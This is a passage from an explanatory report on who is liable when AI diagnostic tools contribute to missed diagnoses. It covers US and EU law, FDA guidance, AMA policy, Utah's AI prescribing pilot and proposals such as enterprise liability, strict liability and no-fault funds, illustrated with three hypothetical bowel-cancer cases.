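| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | Diagnosis was the physicians' job, and she had no evidence that HeartWise did its own job badly |
| Negligence by the clinic and its physicians | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
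| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | There was evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | He saw its sign and brochure only after he arrived, and nothing showed that they changed his decision |

The licence agreement mattered to the negligence claim against HeartWise because it said the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded that HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the physicians had to interpret scans, diagnose and refer. HeartWise could have been at fault for wrong data entry or inaccurate protocols, but Alicia Sampson had alleged neither. On appeal she argued that the programme was badly designed, but she had not included that claim in her complaint. Her own cardiology expert said the programme suited people in their fifties,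 and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.

The developer's licence left final decisions to doctors, and this was part of the court's reasoning on negligence. The fraud claim went back to the trial court. Bettelheim reports that the developer wasn't liable because of the licence. This account omits the fraud claim and overstates the clause's effect. The court did not decide whether a developer would be liable if a patient alleged from the start that the software's design was defective and had an expert to explain how. It also did not decide whether the software was a product, because the complaint relied only on negligence and fraud.

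The fraud claim shows the risk of advertising more than the contract promises. HeartWise's brochure said its assessment spared patients months of searching for the right diagnosis, but in court the company called the programme a screening tool that left diagnosis to doctors. A company that markets its AI as better than physicians, then relies on the physician's judgement as a defence when a patient sues, would face the same risk.

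### What the hospital answers for

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If an employed GP carelessly approves a plan that ignores the man's anaemia, he can usually claim from her employer. It makes little difference whether she used the hospital's software or a chatbot on her own phone. Many US physicians are independent contractors, and hospitals are less often liable for them. Courts may still hold a hospital responsible if it presented the contractors to patients as its own staff.

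The hospital can also be negligent itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that hospitals must maintain safe equipment, select competent physicians, oversee care and adopt adequate rules. Many other states recognise similar duties. Courts have rarely had to apply these duties to AI, but the duties seem to cover choosing, configuring and monitoring a tool.

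Penda's clinics in Kenya illustrate what could go wrong at each step. Only 1.5% of the patients in the randomised trial of AI Consult were over 55, so a clinic with mostly elderly patients would be careless to buy such a tool based on that trial alone. Penda also chose when the software would raise an alert. If a hospital sets the threshold so high that a warning about weight loss never appears, the hospital made that choice, even if a vendor supplied the model. Penda did not learn that its alerts were slow until staff sat with clinicians at work. A hospital that never checks whether alerts reach the screen could miss the same fault.

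Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He says in Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most US states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool it is using. Patients do usually sue the provider, but the maker may also be liable.

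### How indemnity clauses move the cost

In an indemnity clause, one party to a contract promises to cover certain losses of the other. Suppose a court finds a hospital 60% responsible and a software vendor 40% responsible for a patient's $2 million loss.

| Contract | Hospital finally pays | Vendor finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Hospital covers all the vendor's losses | $2 million | Nothing |
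| Vendor covers the hospital's losses up to $200,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Vendor covers all the hospital's losses | Nothing | $2 million |

The patient should receive $2 million in every row, because a contract between the hospital and the vendor doesn't reduce what they owe him. But an indemnity protects the hospital only as far as the vendor can pay. If the vendor is a small start-up without insurance, the hospital may recover nothing, and in some states it could also have to pay the patient the vendor's share. The indemnity may also exclude claims about clinical decisions, which are the kind a missed diagnosis produces.

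Unlike an indemnity, HeartWise's clause assigned medical decisions to the clinic, which helped the company argue that it had no duty to diagnose Sampson.

### Which software the FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support for health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

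1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January, which replaced the 2022 guidance. According to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), it was unusual that the agency did not ask for public comment before issuing the 6 January version.

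The FDA's new guidance is more lenient than its 2022 version, under which software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that a single recommendation can now be acceptable, and so can some risk scores. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The guidance applies this to a tool that gives a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, even if it names just one condition because the alternatives are highly improbable.

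| Software | Likely status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses for a GP from symptoms and blood results | Not a device, if she can review the basis |
| Ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality on a scan | Device |
| Warns a clinician that a patient may have sepsis | Device, because the decision is urgent |
| Recommends a diagnosis or treatment to the patient | Device |

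The deciding question for the GP's tool is whether the GP can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language which information the software uses, how the maker developed and tested it, and on what kinds of patients. The output should also point out missing information about the patient. Software in one of the guidance's examples fails this test. It learned from 100,000 cases and suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but the physician can't tell which information it used or which variables influenced its advice. An LLM could fail for similar reasons, because even if it cites a guideline, its maker would struggle to show why it ranked bowel cancer third.

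The fourth criterion is meant to prevent automation bias, which the FDA thinks is worse when decisions are urgent. Cooley objects that the agency's only source for this is an aviation paper from 2004. Better evidence now suggests a different problem, which is that people may not check the software even when they can. Many students in the Australian prescribing experiment followed wrong alerts they could have checked. But software can meet the criterion as long as physicians are able to review its reasoning, even if most of them don't.

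Software that isn't regulated as a medical device needs no FDA review before clinicians use it, but its maker can still be sued. FDA review can protect a maker from some lawsuits, depending on the type of review. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims about devices that have gone through full premarket approval. Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and federal law usually doesn't block such claims about these devices.

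### The framework under discussion in late 2026

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI is the kind that produces new text or images. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA's discussion paper would grade each software function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The scale for independence runs from giving information, through directing someone's action, to acting under supervision or alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for makers, gives some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison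 ivy ranks low, and telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Needless referrals would also count as errors, so a maker couldn't make its software look safe by having it send everyone to hospital.

Testing would be based partly on how medicine assesses physicians. Makers would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through standard tests of knowledge and safety, then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently alongside normal care. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA might compare the software with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician". That would bring device regulation closer to the standard of care that courts apply to physicians.

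The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit products whose underlying model changes, sometimes because another company updated it. But more errors would then reach patients before anyone found them. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to look for these errors, Bettelheim reports, while the device makers' association AdvaMed wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring out of proportion to a product's risk. Groups representing health care providers have lobbied the agency to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

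### Europe treats software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly covers software, including AI and programs that run on a remote server. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

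This settles a doubt that European courts shared with American ones. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. But a diagnostic chatbot is software, so its maker can't escape liability just by arguing that it only gives advice.

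The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the man with bowel cancer presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for patients with old blood results, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the man may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

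A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect software to be right every time, so a wrong diagnosis isn't automatically a defect.

The physician's role helps a maker less in the EU than in the US. If a defect and a physician's mistake together caused the harm, the maker's liability to the patient isn't reduced, though the maker may be able to recover part of the cost from the physician or her employer. A contract like HeartWise's can't exclude or limit that liability. A hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can count as the maker. England is outside the directive, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it's unclear whether the Act covers stand-alone software.

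The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Makers of high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. For medical devices, these rules were due to start in August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028. The trials with AI-trained physicians suggest that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

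The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove negligence when AI was involved, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Negligence claims against physicians and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's law. The product rules may make it easier for a patient to get evidence from the maker than from the hospital that set up the software.

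### Utah's insured AI prescriber

If software acts without a physician, its maker can't blame a physician for errors. Utah is testing such software on prescription renewals, which are simpler than diagnosis. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can relax its own rules for a supervised trial. In January 2026, the state approved a 12-month pilot with the company Doctronic (Deseret News, 2026).

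Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 common medicines, but not painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and a random 10% after that, according to Fortune (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) instead describes the first review as covering 250 patients. The company says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 80 disagreements, and a 10% sample would include about eight of them. The 99.2% figure doesn't show whether the system or the clinician was right when they disagreed.

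The AI may also lack information that a patient's usual doctor has. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The company says this ensures that the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. But the insurance pays when the company owes money, and a court would still have to decide whether the company owed the patient the same duty of care as a prescriber. In an Alabama case, both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a health care provider under the state's malpractice law. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled the question for AI prescribers, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

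The policy makes it more likely that an injured patient would receive any compensation the company owed. Anderson told Tanner that it might be a sign that technology companies are accepting a share of liability, particularly for more autonomous products. Mello says that most of the drugs in the pilot are low-risk. That presumably makes the pilot easier to insure. An insurer would find it harder to price a policy for first visits about tiredness, because a missed cancer might not be discovered for months or years.

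## Where should accountability for a diagnostic error sit?

It would probably work best for the hospital or clinic to pay the injured patient first, then recover money from the maker if the software was at fault. The physician would still answer for whatever she could reasonably have seen and checked. Others would put the main burden on the physician, the maker or a public fund. They disagree partly because they want different things from accountability. The party that can most easily compensate a patient may not be the one that could have prevented the error, and neither necessarily deserves blame.

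### The physician who decides

The traditional answer is that a physician is responsible for her decision, whatever she consulted. She can examine the patient, order another test and reject the software's advice. Because her licence and reputation are at stake, she has a reason to check that advice carefully. The rule also helps the patient, who knows whom to ask for an explanation and doesn't have to learn how an LLM works.

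In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards that license and discipline physicians, issued guidance holding physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. Under this guidance, a physician who follows AI advice should be ready to explain why, and one who departs from it should record her reasons. A physician who follows the advice without any reason of her own may be providing substandard care even if the patient does well.

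Asking physicians for their reasons is sensible, but LLMs supply reasons along with their answers, and a physician who is convinced by a wrong explanation can repeat it to the board in good faith. The requirement is therefore better at catching physicians who never thought about the advice than those who were misled by it.

A speaker at a 2025 American Medical Association (AMA) webinar argued that developers must disclose more about their tools because physicians are ultimately responsible for the outcome (Medical Economics, 2025). The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, takes a similar approach. It would protect developers from many lawsuits over their model's errors if they published how it works and where it fails, while physicians who used it would keep their usual duties. But disclosure doesn't tell a physician whether the model's advice about a particular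 patient is wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave critics of this position their best-known phrase in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

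One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was closed, and their next steps made the accident worse. They made mistakes, but the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

A physician may have only one minute to approve each AI write-up. If a write-up omits the anaemia of a 58-year-old man who is losing weight, her signature is the last human act before the harm and the easiest one to find. But blaming her leaves the cause in place, because the next physician will get the same kind of write-up and the same minute to read it.

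There are two main objections to Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". The first is that it describes how blame tends to fall but doesn't settle how little control is enough to excuse someone. Control comes in degrees, and a GP who could have opened the old blood result in ten seconds had much more of it than an operator with a misleading light. The second is that a careless physician could use the phrase as an excuse.

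The other objection is that an employer or insurer usually pays the patient, so the physician rarely bears the financial loss. The payment can still harm her career, though, because US insurers must report malpractice payments they make for a physician to a national database, which hospitals check before they let her practise there.

### The party best placed to prevent the harm

Tanner reports that the AMA wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent or limit the harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the vendor or the organisation that bought the tool, and that placing all liability on the end user "seems misguided".

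The economic case for this view goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose a tool used by 10,000 GPs sometimes lacks a patient's older blood results. The maker can add a warning once. If the GPs have to look for missing results themselves, at one minute per visit and 20 visits each a day, they will together spend more than 3,000 hours a day.

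The principle is harder to apply after an injury. The GP, the hospital and the maker could usually each have done something to prevent it, and they will disagree about whose precaution would have been cheapest. Unless someone compensates the patient in the meantime, he has to wait for them to resolve the dispute.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a brief issued by the AMA in October 2026 gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against harm from the software when others control so much of how it is built and used. It presents this approach as a way both to protect patients and to support responsible innovation.

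Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also targets vendors' indemnity clauses. A small practice may be unable to negotiate these clauses, and limiting them would leave the vendor with the cost of its own errors and a reason to fix them. A complete ban would go too far, because a hospital that raises an alert threshold against the vendor's advice should be able to promise to cover the consequences.

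In November, the AMA adopted a policy calling for new federal and state laws. As Bettelheim describes it, the laws would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product and it causes a harmful error, the hospital, health system, insurer or vendor would be responsible. AI companies would also have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

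Some of this predates the current products. An earlier AMA policy, reproduced in Nashville Medical News, assigned all applicable liability to anyone who mandates the use of AI and required developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for misdiagnosis.

Compulsory insurance is the easiest of these proposals to defend. It would help ensure that even a small start-up could pay a patient who wins a claim. An insurer also has to estimate how often the product will cause harm, so it will ask the maker for evidence and may charge more for a riskier tool.

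### What does "as intended" mean?

The value of the AMA's shield depends on what counts as using a product as intended, and the maker usually writes the instructions. If the instructions require physicians to check every output against the record, a GP who skipped the check loses her protection. Few physicians check everything, so the shield would cover hardly anyone. If intended use does not include checking, the shield could protect even a GP who accepted an obviously wrong answer.

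A maker could also protect itself by defining the intended use narrowly. HeartWise's licence left medical decisions to the clinic, and a chatbot's terms could likewise rule out diagnosis even while its advertising encouraged physicians to use it for that. Legislators could prevent this by basing the definition of intended use on how the maker markets the product and how it knows physicians use it.

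The AMA wants physicians to have this protection and keep their authority. In June 2026, it adopted policies under which AI serves, in its words, as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", and its August framework kept doctors central to patient care. *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* (Pierce, 2026) reports that the AMA will work on standards for clinical decision support, which could require tools to show the evidence behind their advice.

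Critics could fairly ask why physicians should keep the final say but not the liability. These demands are consistent only if the protection from liability is limited to what physicians can't control, such as a missing input or a hidden flaw, and doesn't cover the judgements they insist on making themselves.

Another dispute is whether software could ever hold a medical licence. A March 2026 resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling licences for AI "providers". The association has since adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. State boards, not the federation, grant licences, and a board can suspend a physician or order her to retrain. Neither sanction makes much sense for software, so an AI that acted without a physician would need some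 other form of accountability.

### Replies from hospitals, makers and patients

Bettelheim reports that hospitals want makers to do more of the monitoring because many systems are too opaque for a hospital to find the flaws. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that health systems are also "deeply concerned" about AI agents in high-risk uses, where clinicians may not know why the software made a particular decision. Opacity is a good reason for makers to do more when the model is at fault, but a poor one when the hospital's own laboratory connection has failed.

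AdvaMed, the device makers' association, has focused on how the FDA regulates these products, which doesn't answer the AMA's demands on liability. A maker could reasonably object that it can't control how much of a case a GP enters, and that a physician who knows she can't be sued has less reason to enter all of it.

Patient advocates and lawyers for injured patients have long opposed limits on malpractice claims, because they can leave patients with the cost of someone else's mistake. The AMA's shield raises the same worry, because it would remove the defendant the patient knows and leave the patient to sue a software company instead.

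That lawsuit could be hard to win. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how an AI product works and to prove that it caused their injury. The parties may also blame one another. So if legislators protect physicians, they should at the same time make it easier for patients to claim from someone else.

### The hospital answers for the whole system

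In *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024), Cohen and Nicholson Price propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries in their care, an arrangement known as enterprise liability. Their main reason is that a tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another, because patients, equipment and records differ, and the hospital is in the best position to measure this and adapt. If the maker withholds the information the hospital needs to do this, liability would move to the maker.

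That condition addresses much of the hospitals' complaint about opacity. It also gives makers a reason to disclose performance data, because secrecy would cost them money. The patient can claim from one organisation, the hospital, which has the lawyers and technical staff to argue with the vendor afterwards.

A doctor can remain personally accountable for an error even when an organisation pays the compensation. In England, a state scheme has covered negligence claims against NHS general practitioners since 2019, but the regulator can still investigate a GP's fitness to practise.

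Hospital liability would probably also encourage hospitals to review AI's performance more. A resolution to the AMA (2026) from its section for hospital medical staff proposed regular (e.g. weekly or monthly) physician-led meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. If most patients' care involved AI, staff could not discuss every patient and would have to audit a selection.

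The proposal fits general practice less well. Two GPs who own a small practice can't test an LLM on thousands of patients, and they are themselves the organisation that would pay for errors. They would need insurance, and a larger body, such as a regional health authority or a professional society, would have to test the tools. A hospital that pays for every mistake may also control its physicians too tightly, for example by making them justify themselves to a manager each time they override the LLM.

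### The responsibility gap and strict liability for makers

Other proposals start from the worry that sometimes nobody is at fault. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns doesn't follow rules its programmer wrote, so neither the programmer nor the user can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms that nobody can justly be blamed for.

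His argument concerned machines that keep learning while in use. A diagnostic LLM usually doesn't change between updates, so its makers can test the version that physicians will use. But they still can't predict each answer, and the physician often can't tell why the model ranked one disease above another.

The best objection is that people can foresee a rate of error without foreseeing each error. A maker that knew how often its software gave dangerous advice still chose to sell it, and the hospital chose to use it. Each can be to blame for its choice if the risk was unreasonable.

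Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people decide how to design AI systems and who will answer for them. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle AI. Patients were also harmed through no one's fault long before AI. A careful GP can miss a cancer that any colleague would have missed. That patient needs money for lost income and care too, and paying him doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

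Under strict liability, the maker would pay whenever a wrong output caused harm, even if the maker had been careful. The legal scholar David Vladeck argued for this rule for self-driving cars in 2014. Applied to diagnosis, it would go further than the new EU directive, which still requires a defect. The maker can spread the cost across all its customers and correct an error in every copy at once. It also makes money from the product, so it seems fair that it should pay for the injuries.

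If software makers had to pay for every cancer their product missed, they could owe more than GPs' insurers do now, even if fewer cancers were missed. Take a hypothetical case in which GPs without AI miss 40 cancers in 100,000 visits, each delay costs the patient $500,000, and ten of the misses involve negligence. The GPs' insurers pay $5 million, or $50 per visit, and the other 30 patients bear losses of $15 million themselves. If software halves the number of missed cancers to 20 and its maker has to pay for all of them, the maker owes $10 million, or $100 per visit.

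Patients are far better off, with half as many delays and full compensation for those that remain. Yet if the maker passes on the cost, the clinic pays twice as much for injuries as it did without the software and may decide not to buy it. The maker also pays for cancers that GPs would have missed anyway, because it is hard to tell which of the 20 those are. A public subsidy could correct this, or a rule that compensates patients for blameless errors whether or not AI was involved.

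### A no-fault fund

Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett propose paying injured patients without asking who was careless in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021). They argue that AI strengthens the long-standing case for this because it will make negligence even harder for patients to prove.

New Zealand already has a public scheme that compensates people injured by medical treatment, and those patients generally can't sue for compensation. A separate commissioner handles complaints about the quality of care. The United States has a narrower fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A fund for AI errors could charge makers or clinics for each use of the software.

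A compensation fund still has to decide which patients qualify, which means judging whether an earlier diagnosis was possible and would have changed the outcome. If the fund covered only AI errors, it would also have to decide whether AI was the cause, and two patients with the same delay could be compensated very differently.

Prevention is a greater problem, because if every maker pays the same charge, a careless one gains nothing by improving. The fund could charge more to makers whose products cause more injuries, but this requires good data on what caused each injury. Leaving safety entirely to regulators is risky too, because the FDA doesn't oversee all the AI that physicians use. Lawsuits can also expose facts that no regulator was looking for, such as the unread ultrasound images in the Alabama heart-screening case.

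### Who would pay in three cases

The table compares the five positions in three versions of the man's case. In each version, he learns nine months late that he has bowel cancer, and earlier treatment would have helped him. The GP's care was negligent in the first and third.

| Who is accountable | GP accepts a wrong answer from an optional chatbot | A required tool lacks a blood result that the GP can't see | GP overrides correct advice |
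|---|---|---|---|
| The physician who decides | GP | GP, unless the rule excuses her | GP |
| Whoever could best prevent the harm | Mainly the GP | Hospital, maker or both | Mainly the GP |
| The hospital or clinic | Clinic | Hospital, with a possible claim against the maker | Clinic |
| The maker, under strict liability | Maker | Maker | Not the maker, so he needs another claim |
| A no-fault fund | Fund | Fund | Fund, if it covers all medical injuries |

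Where the table lists the GP, her insurer or employer would normally pay.

### An optional chatbot gives a wrong answer

The GP asks a chatbot on her own phone about the man's tiredness and weight loss. It suggests a thyroid problem, and she accepts this without opening his record, which shows his old anaemia. She could have prevented the harm most easily, by checking the record for a few seconds or ordering a blood count. The maker could also have designed the chatbot to ask about earlier blood tests, and the clinic could have provided a tool that reads the record.

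Holding the GP responsible works fairly well here, because she will probably check next time. Some GPs might instead stop using chatbots, or stop mentioning that they do. Under the AMA's policy, her liability would depend on the chatbot's intended use. If the maker sells it to physicians for diagnosis, she might be protected even though she skipped an easy check, and the man would have to claim from the maker. She would have no protection if the chatbot's terms exclude diagnosis.

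A clinic that had to pay would want to ban private chatbots or supply one it had tested. A ban is hard to enforce on a GP's own phone, so supplying a chatbot is more promising, and would also leave a record of what the GP asked. Strict liability would give the maker a reason to add the missing question, but the GP would have less reason to check, so the medical board would have to enforce the GP's duty to check. A fund would pay the man sooner but change nobody's behaviour unless someone also investigated the error.

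### A required tool lacks a blood result

In the second case, the hospital makes the GP use a tool that summarises the record and suggests a diagnosis. A blood test last week showed anaemia, but a failed connection kept the result out of both the tool and the record. The tool treats the missing value as normal and suggests a thyroid problem. The GP reasonably believes the man has just had a normal blood count, so she doesn't repeat the test.

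Bettelheim reports that the AMA uses a similar example, in which AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the physician may be unable to verify it. Nothing on the GP's screen gave her a reason to suspect a fault, but the hospital could have monitored the connection, and the maker could have designed the software to display "no result received" instead of treating the missing result as normal.

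If the GP had to answer for this error, she would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over. She might respond by repeating every blood test, which would waste money without fixing the connection. Ordinary negligence law would probably excuse her, but the man would then have to work out whether the hospital or the maker was careless, and each has an incentive to blame the other.

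The AMA's rule for required tools makes sense in this case, because whoever removes a physician's choice of tool should accept more of the risk. But the rule covers "hospitals, health systems, insurers and health tech vendors" and doesn't specify which of them should pay the man. Under enterprise liability, the hospital would pay him, and it would repair the connection and set up an alarm for the next failure. If the maker had hidden how its software handles missing values, the hospital could recover some or all of the money from the maker, which would then have a reason to change the display everywhere. Strict liability for the maker alone would do less to get the connection repaired, because the hospital would pay nothing.

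### A physician overrides correct advice

In the last case, the clinic's tool flags the anaemia and suggests bowel cancer. The GP attributes the man's weight loss to grief for his wife, dismisses the alert and doesn't order a blood count or arrange a timely review. She had the information and could have acted on it. The clinic may share responsibility if it had set the tool to raise so many false alarms that its physicians stopped reading them. The maker's software was right, so the man could not recover damages from the maker under strict liability for wrong outputs.

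The AMA's proposed shield probably wouldn't protect this GP either, because the AI product didn't injure her patient. That limit could encourage other physicians to follow AI advice they think is probably wrong, when physicians already accept too many wrong answers. Suppose another GP thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI's advice is wrong, and that the patient will come to harm if she makes the wrong choice. If she follows the advice, the risk of harm is 70%, but the shield may protect her. If she overrides it, the risk falls to 30%, but she may be liable for any harm.

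Legislators could avoid this by protecting any reasonable, documented decision, whether the physician followed the AI or overrode it. The protection would cover a GP who wrote down why she doubted an alert and ordered a blood count, but not one who dismissed the alert without thinking. Physicians would have a reason to record their thinking and order an inexpensive test, and no legal reason to prefer the software's answer to their own.

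A clinic that has to pay for negligent care whether the physician accepted the tool's advice or overrode it also has no reason to favour acceptance. After the man's case, it can review all its physicians' overrides and check how often the dismissed alerts were right. If they were usually right, the physicians need to take them more seriously. If almost all were false alarms, the clinic should change the threshold or press the maker for a better tool.
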